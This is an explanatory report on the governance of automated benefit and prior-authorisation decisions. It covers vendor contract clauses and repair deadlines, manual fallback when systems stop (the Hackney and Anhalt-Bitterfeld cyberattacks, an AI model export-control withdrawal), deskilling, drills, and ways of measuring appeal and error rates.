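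The Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines on July 16 against taking up the resolution, as Olsen reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2026). In June, however, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that barred federal money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents can try again to stop the pilot through the next spending bill.

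### Deloitte and the price of a repair

WISeR's deadlines cover individual requests. State systems that decide who qualifies for Medicaid also need deadlines for repairs, because a software fault can keep cutting people off until someone fixes it. The consulting firm Deloitte dominates this business. Pradhan and Liss reported in 2024 that 25 states had awarded it contracts, together worth at least $6 billion, to design, build or operate eligibility systems. The title of their later investigation for KFF Health News sums up its findings: *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions and Take Years To Fix*.

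This is partly because a contract can treat a repair as either a defect or a change. If the software fails to do what the state specified, the vendor normally has to fix it at its own expense, at least during a warranty period. If the software meets the specification but the specification was wrong, the state orders a change and pays for it. The two sides could easily disagree about which category applies to Ruiz's matching rule. Her agency may have asked the vendor to "match claimants to wage records" without saying which fields to compare. The vendor could then argue that it delivered a match as specified, even if the agency obviously meant a match to the right woman.

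Suppose the vendor quotes $60,000 for the change (400 hours at $150 an hour) and offers to include it in its next software release, in three months. In those three months, the agency will wrongly withhold almost $1.5 million from the 600 people whose records it has confused. A contract should not let a dispute over who pays delay the repair. It could require the vendor to switch off a faulty rule within one working day and correct it within ten, and leave the dispute until afterwards.

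Vendors can reasonably answer some criticism of slow repairs by pointing out that states own these systems and set their policies, that Medicaid rules change often, and that a hurried change to one rule can break another. These are good reasons to allow time for testing a permanent repair, but suspending a rule that is cutting off eligible people usually takes much less work.

Tennessee shows how long people can wait when a contract does not get errors fixed quickly. In 2019, the state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, began using a new eligibility system, built largely by Deloitte for about $400 million. People who had lost coverage sued in March 2020 in a class action now known as *A.M.C. v. Smith*. In August 2024, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process. He wrote that eligible people should not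 need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get coverage.

The defendant was the director of TennCare. Deloitte was not a party, because the state has the legal duty to provide coverage and hearings, whoever built the software. A ruling of this kind can force an agency to change its conduct, but it does not by itself entitle the agency to faster work from the vendor. The agency has to negotiate that right in advance. For instance, a state that ordinarily has 90 days to decide a Medicaid appeal might require its vendor to produce the records within five working days, so that waiting for them does not use up the time for the hearing.

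### Logs and step-in rights

An agency cannot enforce a repair deadline if only the vendor can see the fault. Its analysts need direct access to the logs, which should record who opened each file and when, as well as how the software reached its result. The contract should require the vendor to keep these logs for at least as long as anyone can appeal, and to hand them over in a form the agency can search. If the agency must request an extract each time, the contract also needs a deadline for delivering the extract.

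Logs can also show how a clinician reviewed a case, which response time doesn't measure. Two clinicians may both decide within the three-day limit, but one may have opened the medical records while the other clicked "refuse" on a summary. The first decision deserves more trust, but the agency can tell the two decisions apart only if the system recorded what each clinician looked at.

When a failure is too serious for deductions, a *step-in right* allows a government to take over part of a vendor's work, or give it to another contractor, until the vendor can do it properly. The clause should name a trigger that leaves little to argue about, such as more than 200 cases over ten days old. If the agency first has to prove a fundamental breach of contract, that may take longer than clearing the queue would have. The clause should also require the vendor to hand over files, passwords and working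 instructions, and to pay the extra cost.

The regional Medicare contractors are natural candidates to step in for a WISeR company. They already receive many of the requests and review claims, and CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing rather than a share of what they refuse. With a trigger of 200 overdue cases, CMS might have transferred Genzeon's backlog to the New Jersey contractor before it reached 459. The contractor would have needed spare clinicians, so CMS would have had to arrange and pay for them beforehand. Agencies can also use step-in rights during an outage if they have people who can do the work.

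### Model clauses leave the number of days blank

Agencies do not have to draft AI contracts from nothing, but the best-known templates will not give them a deadline for appeals.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers updated in 2025 with the European Commission's support, are the most detailed on oversight. The version for high-risk systems requires logging, technical documentation and measures that let people oversee the system, and obliges the supplier to help the public body explain decisions. Public bodies attach these clauses to a main contract, which must cover payment, delivery times and liability. A buyer who copies the clauses but neglects the main contract could be entitled to the logs but have no deadline for receiving them.

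The GovAI Coalition, a network of mainly local and state governments that the city of San José started in 2023, publishes a template vendor agreement and a fact sheet in which companies describe how they trained and tested their systems. This information helps a buyer choose a system and write sensible performance standards, but it does not specify how many days a vendor has to help with an appeal.

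US federal agencies are also subject to OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which tells them to protect their data, avoid depending on one vendor, and include contract terms that let them monitor performance and meet the safeguards for high-impact AI. These terms could support an appeals deadline, but the memorandum does not set one. It does not bind the states, which sign most of the contracts for Medicaid eligibility systems.

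The same template may cover a translation tool and a fraud detector, so a single number of days would be wrong for many buyers. The drafters could instead leave blanks for the number of days, the deduction, and what happens to the claimant, and require the buyer to fill them in. An official who had to write "none" for what happens to the claimant would at least notice the omission.

### Could a tight deadline cause hasty refusals?

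A stricter deadline could do harm under WISeR's payment formula, because refusing may be the easiest way for a reviewer to meet it. A clinician with 40 files due by five o'clock can approve treatments she has not properly assessed, or refuse them for inadequate documentation and let the doctors resubmit. Refusing is more tempting when her employer earns $900 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

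However, the pilot does not show that its deadline caused refusals. EFF found that in the first three months Virtix refused more requests than it approved and also failed to answer on time. Its refusals may have been correct, hasty or influenced by the payment formula. Its record does show that slow answers are not necessarily careful, especially as some of its letters arrived blank or incomplete.

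Most of a long wait is time in a queue, which does not improve the decision. A programme can meet a shorter limit by adding reviewers or by reducing the number of files. WISeR has begun to reduce the number by letting doctors qualify for an exemption from routine review if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90 percent of them approved. This leaves reviewers more time for other files.

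The contract can also penalize rushed decisions. With a deduction of $25 a day, a clinician who needs two more days to obtain a scan costs her company $50. If a refusal that the company or an appeal body later reverses costs it $500, on top of the lost payment, waiting for the scan is cheaper whenever it has more than a one in ten chance of preventing a wrong refusal. The vendor could still ask for more time, but only once, and it would have to name the missing evidence.

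Measuring the time from the first request to the final answer would remove another incentive to refuse early. WISeR's guide gives each resubmission its own three-day limit, so a company could refuse a patient twice, approve the third request and still meet every deadline. Under the longer measure, Edgerly's case would count as one wait of more than seven weeks. The time after a refusal that Virtix later reversed would count against the company, but not the time his doctor took to reply.

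What happens when a deadline passes has to depend on the stakes. Ruiz's payments should resume, because a few hundred dollars paid in error is a smaller loss than an eviction. Automatic approval would also suit many repeat injections for patients they have already helped. It would be a poor rule for surgery to fuse bones in the neck, because the surgery can't be undone and can harm a patient who didn't need it. Those requests could go automatically to a clinician outside the company, who would have one more day to decide. The company would pay for the review.

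## Can staff take over by hand when the system is switched off?

Staff can usually take over part of the work, and which part matters a great deal. After hackers shut down many of Hackney Council's computers in London in 2020, most people who already received housing benefit kept getting it, but one man whose claim needed a fresh decision waited a year. The preparations that would probably help most are records that staff can open without the system and an agreed order of priority, since there won't be enough people to decide every case. Staff also need to remember how to decide a claim, and the best evidence on how people lose that kind of skill comes from other professions.

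### Why a system might stop

The reason for a stoppage affects how much warning staff get and what they have left to work with.

| Reason | Likely warning | What staff can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Often very little, but usually not for long |
| Attack | None | Possibly no records, email or payment system |
| Court order | Weeks or months of litigation | The agency's records |
| Discovered error | As much as the agency allows itself | The records, some of which may be wrong |
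| Supplier withdraws | Possibly hours | The agency's own records, but perhaps not the vendor's |

Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in 2015 after an error was discovered, and a court order ended Arkansas's home-care formula in 2018. A system can also stop because its supplier withdraws, as happened in a prominent case in 2026.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality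 on that scale. Tech Policy Press reported that the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again about two weeks later. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and customers began to regain access on July 1, 19 days after the order.

The legal publication Lawfare described this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In October 2026, another Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the government now had a licensing system in practice. If that is right, a similar interruption could happen.

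There is no public evidence that the June withdrawal delayed a benefit decision anywhere. But an agency that buys claims software may not know whose model runs inside it. Step-in rights would not help if the replacement contractor relied on the same model. Moving to a different model may be quicker than going back to paper, but the new model will make different mistakes, so someone has to test it before the agency uses it to refuse claims.

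### Hackney kept paying but could not recalculate

The attack on Hackney began on October 11, 2020. The hackers encrypted 440,000 files and deleted a tenth of the council's backup before staff could intervene, according to the ICO's *London Borough of Hackney reprimanded following cyber-attack* (2024). The council still had email, telephones and a website because it had already moved some services to outside servers. Rob Miller, the director who ran its IT, told UKAuthority that the first priorities included continuing to pay housing benefit and staff wages.

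Most housing benefit payments continued. Within two weeks, 184 households had been paid three working days late, and the council expected to pay nearly 5,000 others as normal, according to Hackney Citizen's *Mayor voices anger at ‘morally repugnant’ cyber attackers as services remain disrupted* (2020). Months later, most of the borough's roughly 35,000 recipients were still getting the right amount, but at any one time hundreds were not, mainly because their circumstances or bank details had changed, as Hackney Citizen's *Cyber attack* reported. Repeating an old payment was probably much easier for the council than calculating a new one.

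Two decisions by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, show how this affected individuals. In *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)* (2021), the council had reduced Miss B's benefits after the tax authority told it her income had risen. On October 9, 2020, two days before the attack, she sent proof that her son had been awarded a disability benefit, which should have increased her payments.

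The council did not amend her claim until July 2021, and in August it paid her arrears going back only to the end of March. It estimated that it owed her another £1,100 for the previous six months, about £40 a week, and could not say when it would pay. An official who had seen her proof could perhaps have approved a provisional £40 a week and corrected it later, if the council had had a procedure for this. Instead, the council initially advised her to keep paying her regular council tax, which the Ombudsman criticised because her bill was already too high.

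Mr B, in *London Borough of Hackney (21 006 884)* (2022), was self-employed. The council had all the documents it needed by mid-September 2020 but had not decided his claim when the attack came. Its benefit systems returned at the end of May 2021, but it did not reassess his housing benefit until September, after working through a backlog. The Ombudsman accepted that the attack was largely outside the council's control but still found service failure in both cases. The council agreed to pay Miss B £250 and Mr B £200.

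Other departments took longer. Housing staff went back to "pen and paper", a director said in the Hackney Gazette. They could still change records by hand so that tenants could bid for homes of the right size, but they could not process new applications to the housing register. By November 2022, the council had accepted 1,024 households as homeless since the attack but had not yet processed 673 of them for the register, according to Hackney Council's *Impact of the Cyber Attack on the Housing Register*.

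Social workers for adults had no case notes until April 2021, so they had to decide what was best for vulnerable people without knowing their history. Hackney Citizen's *Council admits it can’t guarantee safety of ‘burnt-out’ social workers* reports that the council's risk register cited the attack as a key reason permanent staff were leaving. The social workers already knew how to do their jobs, so a readable copy of the files would have helped them much more than practice in making decisions.

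### Anhalt-Bitterfeld and the borrowed desks

Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a district of about 157,000 people in eastern Germany, had less to fall back on. A cyberattack on July 5, 2021 affected all IT systems at all its offices, and the district could provide no services to residents. It declared a disaster on July 9, which allowed it to call for outside help, and ended the emergency nearly seven months later, on February 2, 2022. Some damage still remained then, according to the 2022 edition of *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland*, the annual report of Germany's federal cyber-security agency, the BSI.

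The attack stopped welfare payments, but not for all seven months. GRC World Forums reported that residents could reach the district only by phone, fax and post. Arendt, in *Anhalt-Bitterfeld district with an IT disaster*, put the gap in benefit payments and official notices at two weeks, with emergency equipment in place from July 26. Arendt worked for a security company with products to sell, so an official figure would be better evidence.

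Some staff resumed work in the nearby city of Halle. From August 9, the city lent the district's driving-licence office two workstations with its usual specialist software, according to Du bist Halle's *Hackerangriff auf den Landkreis Anhalt-Bitterfeld* (2021). Staff could process files there but not see the public. Two workstations can't replace a district office, but such an agreement costs little to arrange in advance.

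Help from a neighbouring authority works only if the neighbour's computers are running. In October 2023, a cyberattack disabled the administrations of the German town of Brilon, its district and every other municipality in the district. Caritas' *Wenn die IT nicht mehr geht* describes a woman whose first housing benefit payment was due two days later. The welfare office had told her she would be better off on housing benefit than on social assistance, and she was left with no money for urgent bills. A plan that only repeats last month's housing benefit payments would have missed her, because she hadn't received one yet.

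### Do caseworkers forget how to decide a claim?

The councils still had staff who could do the work, but they had lost their records. An agency that has let software decide claims for ten years may have its records but no staff who can decide claims by hand.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, observed that designers automate a task partly because people are unreliable at it, then expect people to take over when the automation fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be out of practice when it stops. The work is also likely to be harder than usual at that point, because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.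 Operators may therefore need the most training on the most reliable systems, because these give them the fewest chances to practise.

Casner and colleagues tested part of this argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They graded 16 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most of the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand remained intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

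*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), published in a Lancet journal, looked for a decline in skill after only three months. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel, and compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

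The AI may not have caused all of that drop. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The pilot study was small and did not follow anyone's skills over time.

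Neither study shows how quickly a benefits caseworker would forget the rules. Forgetting should be less dangerous for a caseworker than for a pilot with a failed instrument, because the caseworker can look up an income limit, ask a colleague and take half an hour. But deciding a claim is almost entirely the kind of thinking that gave the pilots trouble, and noticing a missing document is a little like spotting a growth on a screen. Bainbridge's point about later generations probably applies best, because a new employee who has only ever approved the software's output never learned to decide claims without it.

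Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. A benefits agency could have each of its 60 caseworkers spend one day a month deciding claims without the software. That would take about 5 percent of their time, the equivalent of three full-time staff. At $2,000 a week each, it would cost about $312,000 a year, although the caseworkers would still be deciding real claims on those days.

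### Sixty people and 5,000 cases

Suppose Ana Ruiz's agency switches off its software in July. The software had been deciding 5,000 cases a day, and 60 staff can each decide 12 a day by hand. Together they would decide 720, or about 14 percent, leaving 4,280 cases undecided every working day. A stoppage as long as the one in June 2026 would last about 13 working days and leave a backlog of 55,640 cases. The same 60 people would need about 77 working days to clear it, even if no new cases arrived.

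Hiring cannot solve this in time, so the agency has to decide in advance which cases don't need an individual decision.

| Type of case | Cases a day | During the stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals with no change reported | 3,500 | Continue at the current amount |
| New applications | 600 | Decide by hand, starting with people who have no other income |
| Changes of circumstances | 500 | Decide by hand, starting with those that would raise a payment |
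| Cuts, debts and fraud flags | 400 | Freeze |

That leaves 1,100 cases a day that need a person, and 60 staff can decide 65 percent of them. If 600 of the 1,100 are urgent, staff can decide all of those and another 120. The remaining 380 wait, so the order about renewals reduces the backlog after 13 days from 55,640 to 4,940, a larger reduction than several hundred extra caseworkers could achieve.

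Some people will receive money they should not. If 2 percent of the renewals should have ended, the agency wrongly continues 910 of them over the 13 days. At $820 each for one extra month, the overpayments total about $746,000. Letting every renewal lapse for a month would withhold about $36.6 million from people who were entitled to it.

When the agency keeps making old payments, it repeats any mistakes in them, as Miss B discovered. It therefore needs a quick way to give a provisional increase to someone with good evidence. It also needs legal authority to extend payments in bulk, which it should obtain before a crisis, while there is time to ask a lawyer or the legislature.

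The assumption of 12 cases a day may be too high. If half the staff have never worked without the software and manage only six, the total falls to 540, fewer than the 600 urgent cases.

### A rehearsal, step by step

Ruiz's agency could find out its real figure by rehearsing with copies of old files, so that a mistake cannot affect anyone's payments.

1. **Order the stop.** The plan names one official and two deputies who may switch the whole system off without asking the vendor. (The review team's power to pause a single faulty rule is separate.) The drill begins with a phone call to one of them outside office hours. After an attack on the German city of Witten, heads of department heard on a Sunday afternoon, and the fire service had a list of phone numbers, according to Hasenberg (2026), in *Cyberattacke Witten*. A list stored only on the disabled server would have been useless.

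2. **Freeze adverse decisions.** Turning off the software may not stop a cut that it ordered yesterday. Staff have to find letters waiting to be printed, deductions already sent to the payments office and debts on their way to a collector. They should not simply approve everything, as Medicare's vendor in Ohio planned to do, because the agency would be paying cash to applicants nobody had checked.

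3. **Retrieve the records.** The BSI recommends keeping at least one backup disconnected from the network and testing regularly that backups work, since attackers now look for them. In the drill, caseworkers open 100 files from that copy on computers that have no connection to the vendor. Each file needs at least an identity number, the current payment, bank details and the evidence behind the last decision.

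4. **Sort the cases.** One team applies the order of priority and passes urgent cases to the caseworkers. The order will need adjusting, so managers should meet every day. Witten's crisis team met late each morning to decide which systems to restore first and what to tell the public.

5. **Decide on paper.** The caseworker fills in a short form with the facts, where they came from, the rule, the amount and the reason. The claimant keeps the same right of appeal. Someone in the payments office then has to show how the money would reach a bank account, because a signed form doesn't pay anyone's rent.

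6. **Reconcile.** When the system returns, staff enter the paper decisions and check that the software does not overwrite them. Underpaid people should come first. The agency also has to review the renewals it extended and the cuts it froze, and a frozen cut should not take effect automatically just because the computer is working again.

After the attack in Witten, officials asked each department to work out how it could carry on without computers. A rehearsal lets departments work this out while they can still look things up.

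### A meeting, a drill or a real switch-off

Most organisations start with a discussion exercise, in which managers talk through an imagined stoppage. In a partial drill, some staff do some of the work by hand, while in a full switch-off everyone does all of it that way.

| | Discussion exercise | Partial drill | Full switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Managers talk for two hours | Ten caseworkers decide copied files for a day | Staff handle a real day's cases without the system |
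| Problems it can reveal | Nobody knows who may order the stop | Files won't open, or staff are slow or make mistakes | Hidden connections between systems, and too few staff |
| Problems it may miss | Forgotten skills | A full day's volume | Exhaustion after several weeks |
| Risk to claimants | None | None | Late payments |

The discussion takes little effort and is worth having, but managers can talk only about weaknesses they have thought of. Miller said that staff at Hackney would have lost the surviving online services too if the council had used its old sign-on system to reach them. A manager could easily overlook a connection like that in a meeting, but switching off the old system for a morning would expose it.

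For most agencies, the partial drill is probably the best use of money. If ten caseworkers decide 80 cases in a day instead of the planned 120, the agency learns that its 60 staff can decide 480, well short of the 600 urgent ones. It can then train more people or simplify the form. It should attempt a full switch-off only after the partial drills go well, and then on a quiet day with the system ready to process the leftover cases that night.

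No drill can reproduce seven months without computers. Hackney's social workers had to carry the extra risk week after week, during a pandemic. A case study from the Local Government Association, which represents English and Welsh councils, describes a council that concluded after an attack that its continuity plans needed to cover a prolonged loss of IT. The discussion exercise is useful here because managers can at least ask what they would do in week ten.

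### What the rules require, and what agencies have published

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making allows either contingency plans or backup systems, so a department could comply without any caseworkers by keeping a second copy of the software. The copy would help in an outage, but not if a court had banned the software or someone had found an error in it, because the copy would have the same problem.

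General continuity guidance does call for exercises. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends a discussion exercise for low-impact systems, a practical exercise for moderate-impact ones and a full-scale exercise for high-impact ones. These exercises mainly test whether technicians can restore the system. NIST lists manual processing as an option but generally considers it acceptable only for short disruptions, so an agency could follow the guide without ever asking a caseworker to decide a claim by hand.

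The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires British councils to maintain plans for continuing their work in an emergency, as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulations made in 2005 require the plans to provide for exercises and staff training. These rules already applied to Hackney when the attack came. But each council can choose what to rehearse, and a flood is a more obvious choice than a benefits system that fails to start.

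No agency appears to have published the results of a drill in which it switched off an AI decision system and had staff decide the cases. Some agencies may have run one privately. They have a reason to keep any weak points secret, since a list of them would help an attacker, but that doesn't justify withholding how many cases staff decided, how many they got right and how long an urgent claimant would have waited.

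## How can anyone tell whether a fallback works?

An agency that has rehearsed a manual takeover still needs to know whether its everyday appeals work. Counting appeals isn't enough, because most of the people it wrongly refuses may never appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 applications, 20,000 of them wrongly. If 10 percent of the wrongly refused people appeal and 90 percent of those win, reviewers correct 1,800 errors, or 9 percent, and the other 18,200 people remain wrongly refused.

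The reviewers in this example are doing well, so more training would not help much. If they caught every error that reached them, they would correct only 200 more. If twice as many wrongly refused people appealed, the reviewers would correct another 1,800 errors. Reducing the wrong refusals from 20,000 to 15,000 would spare 5,000 people the need to appeal. But the appeal figures give the agency no reason to increase appeals or reduce wrong refusals, since it could truthfully report that reviewers had overturned fewer than 2 percent of its refusals.

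### How few refusals people appeal

Some of the best recent figures come from US health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, refused all or part of 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these refusals, and the insurers changed at least part of their decision in 80.7 percent of the appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation. That comes to about 380,000 successful appeals, or 9 percent of all refusals. (The match with the example above is a coincidence, because nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million refusals were wrong.)

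About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. Insurers might have reversed less than the 80.7 percent they reversed on appeal, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if insurers had reversed even 20 percent, they would have overturned about 730,000 refusals, almost twice as many as were overturned on appeal.

These are private companies' decisions, and the figures do not show how many of them involved software. In traditional Medicare, people appealed only 6.4 percent of refusals in 2022. Those appeals overturned 1,323 of about 72,000 refusals, or less than 2 percent.

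There is less evidence on why people don't appeal. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a billing company's second-hand account, mentions a KFF survey in which many people did not know how to file an appeal. Appeal rates also seem to depend on the insurer. KFF found that they ranged from 1.6 percent of refusals at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS Health, although Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals. Complicated software may discourage people too. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* points out that if a model uses hundreds of factors, a person may be unable to tell which one to object to.

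### What a reversal rate can hide

A low reversal rate may mean that the original decisions were accurate or that reviewers approve whatever the software produced. A high rate may mean that careful reviewers are correcting a poor system's mistakes, that claimants left out a document the first time, or that reviewers give in to anyone who complains.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) shows how hard the rates are to interpret. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67 percent covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not show a fall from 80.7 percent. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage may partly reflect better reviewing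 of appeals rather than worse first decisions. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages the insurers to look more closely at appeals.

Even very accurate software can have a high reversal rate on appeal. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims and gets 99 percent right. If the 1,000 people it got wrong are nearly the only ones who appeal, reviewers should reverse almost every decision they see. The ICO notes that a model is more likely to be wrong about people whose circumstances differ a lot from those in its training data.

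For the same reason, an agency should not set a target for its reversal rate. A manager could lower the rate by making reviewers nervous about overruling the software.

### Planting errors and making test calls

An agency can keep testing its reviewers after launch by mixing files with known errors, and some that are correct, into the ordinary queue. The *catch rate* is the share of the planted errors that reviewers reverse, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct decisions that they also reverse. With these two numbers, the agency can estimate how many of the decisions people appeal are really wrong:

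**share that are wrong = (reversal rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)**

Here are two agencies with the same reversal rate:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Appealed decisions that are wrong | 28% | 56% |
| Appeals in which reviewers uphold a wrong decision | 1% | 28% |

Agency B has worse software and worse reviewers, and the two faults cancel out in the published figure.

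The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers must not recognise them as planted. The agency also needs enough of them, because with 50 planted errors, Agency B's catch rate of 50 percent could be off by 14 points either way. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise, which uses deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

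Test callers can find out whether a claimant can reach a reviewer, which planted files do not show. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began testing its tax help line. In 1978, a congressional committee asked government auditors to check the line. In their first, small test, the IRS answered about 96 percent of calls, in a minute on average, and 87 percent of its answers were correct. Specialists, who took harder questions, answered only 79 percent correctly. The IRS objected to the auditors' methods and in 1988 built its own test-call system, which the auditors then checked. The IRS now reviews a random sample of recorded calls and reports that about 90 percent of its answers on tax law are correct.

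US unemployment offices have no comparable programme. Independent researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021 and found that fewer than 40 percent of those to unemployment agencies reached a person.

For appeals, test callers should ask whether the person who answers can change the decision, and keep timing until they reach someone who can. Suppose that of 100 callers, 60 get through to a person but only 15 reach someone who can restore a payment. The agency's phone statistics would record 60 answered calls, although only 15 callers had a working fallback. Some test callers should need an interpreter or have no internet access, and the agency would have to create dummy files so that staff have something to look up.

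### Second opinions and random checks

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides the same case without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. If two equally good reviewers make their mistakes independently and disagree about 15 percent of yes-or-no cases, each is wrong about 8 percent of the time. But reviewers often make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who see only "income $2,900" on the fictional Ana Ruiz's file will agree and both be wrong. The second reviewer should therefore get the source records, even if the first did not.

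These tests still don't cover people who never appealed. To estimate how many of them were wrongly refused, the agency needs to take a random sample of unappealed refusals and decide each one again. If 80 of 400 were wrong, the error rate is 20 percent, with a margin of about 4 points either way (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.039). Suppose 94,000 of the 100,000 refused people never appealed. The agency has then probably refused between 15,000 and 22,600 of them wrongly.

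The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the agency, so 400 cases would also be enough for a million refusals. At three hours each, they would take 1,200 hours, or 48 weeks for one reviewer who has 25 hours a week for casework. The estimate is much less precise for small groups. If only 20 of the 400 people have a rare disability, the margin for them is about 18 points, so the agency should sample more of them.

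Some agencies already face checks of this kind. Ho and colleagues explain that the US Department of Labor audits 60 to 100 unemployment decisions in each state every quarter. Auditors score each decision out of 100, deducting points for poor fact-finding, misapplied law or inadequate written reasons, and a decision fails if it scores below 95. The department expects 75 percent of each state's decisions to pass. Between 2010 and 2019, states met that standard only about half the time, and New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5 percent of the time. The pass rate from one quarter's sample of 60 can be off by about 11 percentage points, but that can't explain ten years of bad results.

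### The argument of "Evaluation as Due Process"

Ho and colleagues argue that the US Constitution requires this kind of measurement when an agency takes away someone's benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot estimate the risk of a wrong decision, so nobody can weigh these factors properly. Ho and colleagues concede that no current law explicitly requires evaluation.

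They also argue that hearings and lawsuits, which deal with one person's case at a time, probably do little to make the whole system more accurate. In the federal case over Michigan's false fraud findings, the court refused to let the claimants sue as a class because their situations varied. Only four claimants remained, and the result depended largely on the wording of the notices they had received. The judges had little reason to ask how the agency could have designed or supervised the software better. Claimants did better in the state case, but both cases came after the damage was done.

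Wisconsin's experience supports continuing to test software after launch. During the pandemic, its unemployment agency used an AI tool to clear holds on claims or leave them for staff, and eliminated its backlog in a month. An official said that the AI "made no mistakes", but state auditors projected weekly error rates ranging from 5.5 to 26.8 percent. The agency had tested the tool only before launch, and it rejected the auditors' recommendation to keep testing. The tool may still have been better than the staff, since about 30 percent of decisions failed a federal audit, though decisions could also fail that audit for poor explanations. Officials said that the tool had not denied anyone benefits.

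Agencies can also fail badly without AI. Missouri's food-assistance agency was so short of staff that it refused people for missing interviews they had no realistic way to schedule. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to evaluate human systems too, since testing only the AI would favour a bad system that happens to be old. They make several proposals:

- Before buying a tool, an agency should measure how accurate and quick its staff are, so that it has something to compare the tool with.
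- The effort should match the stakes. Software that digitises forms may need only spot checks, but a system that decides claims needs field trials, tests for bias and regular human checks of its decisions.
- Measurement should continue after launch and cover whether people can use the system as well as whether its decisions are correct.
- Contracts should reserve money for evaluation. An agency could try several vendors on small contracts before choosing one, and negotiate a refund if the software performs much worse than promised.

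They put more weight on what happens after launch than Green, who would have agencies first prove that people and software work well together. They worry that heavy requirements before launch would leave agencies stuck with systems like Missouri's, and they would let small pilots go ahead with lighter checks. But they would keep civil servants handling appeals and complex cases, and move staff away from approving every routine decision.

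There is strong evidence that appeals miss most errors, but less evidence that measuring errors reduces them. The federal government has checked samples of food-assistance refusals for years, and the share that states handled improperly rose from 34 percent in 2019 to 45 percent in 2023. These figures include procedural faults such as inadequate notice, so many of the people refused may not have qualified for benefits. States have to share the cost if their payment error rates are high, but they face no penalty for improper refusals. A state that learns it is wrongly turning people away may therefore have little financial reason to stop.

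An evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. In 1989 the IRS tested a program that guided its phone staff through each question, and early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. The auditors pointed out that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund the program without further tests.

### What an audit can't do for Ruiz

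Suppose Ruiz's agency samples 400 refusals and hers is not among them. The agency learns that about 20 percent of refusals are wrong, but not whether hers is, and she still has no money. The ICO says spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention under UK law, because the organisation starts them and that right is for the affected person to exercise.

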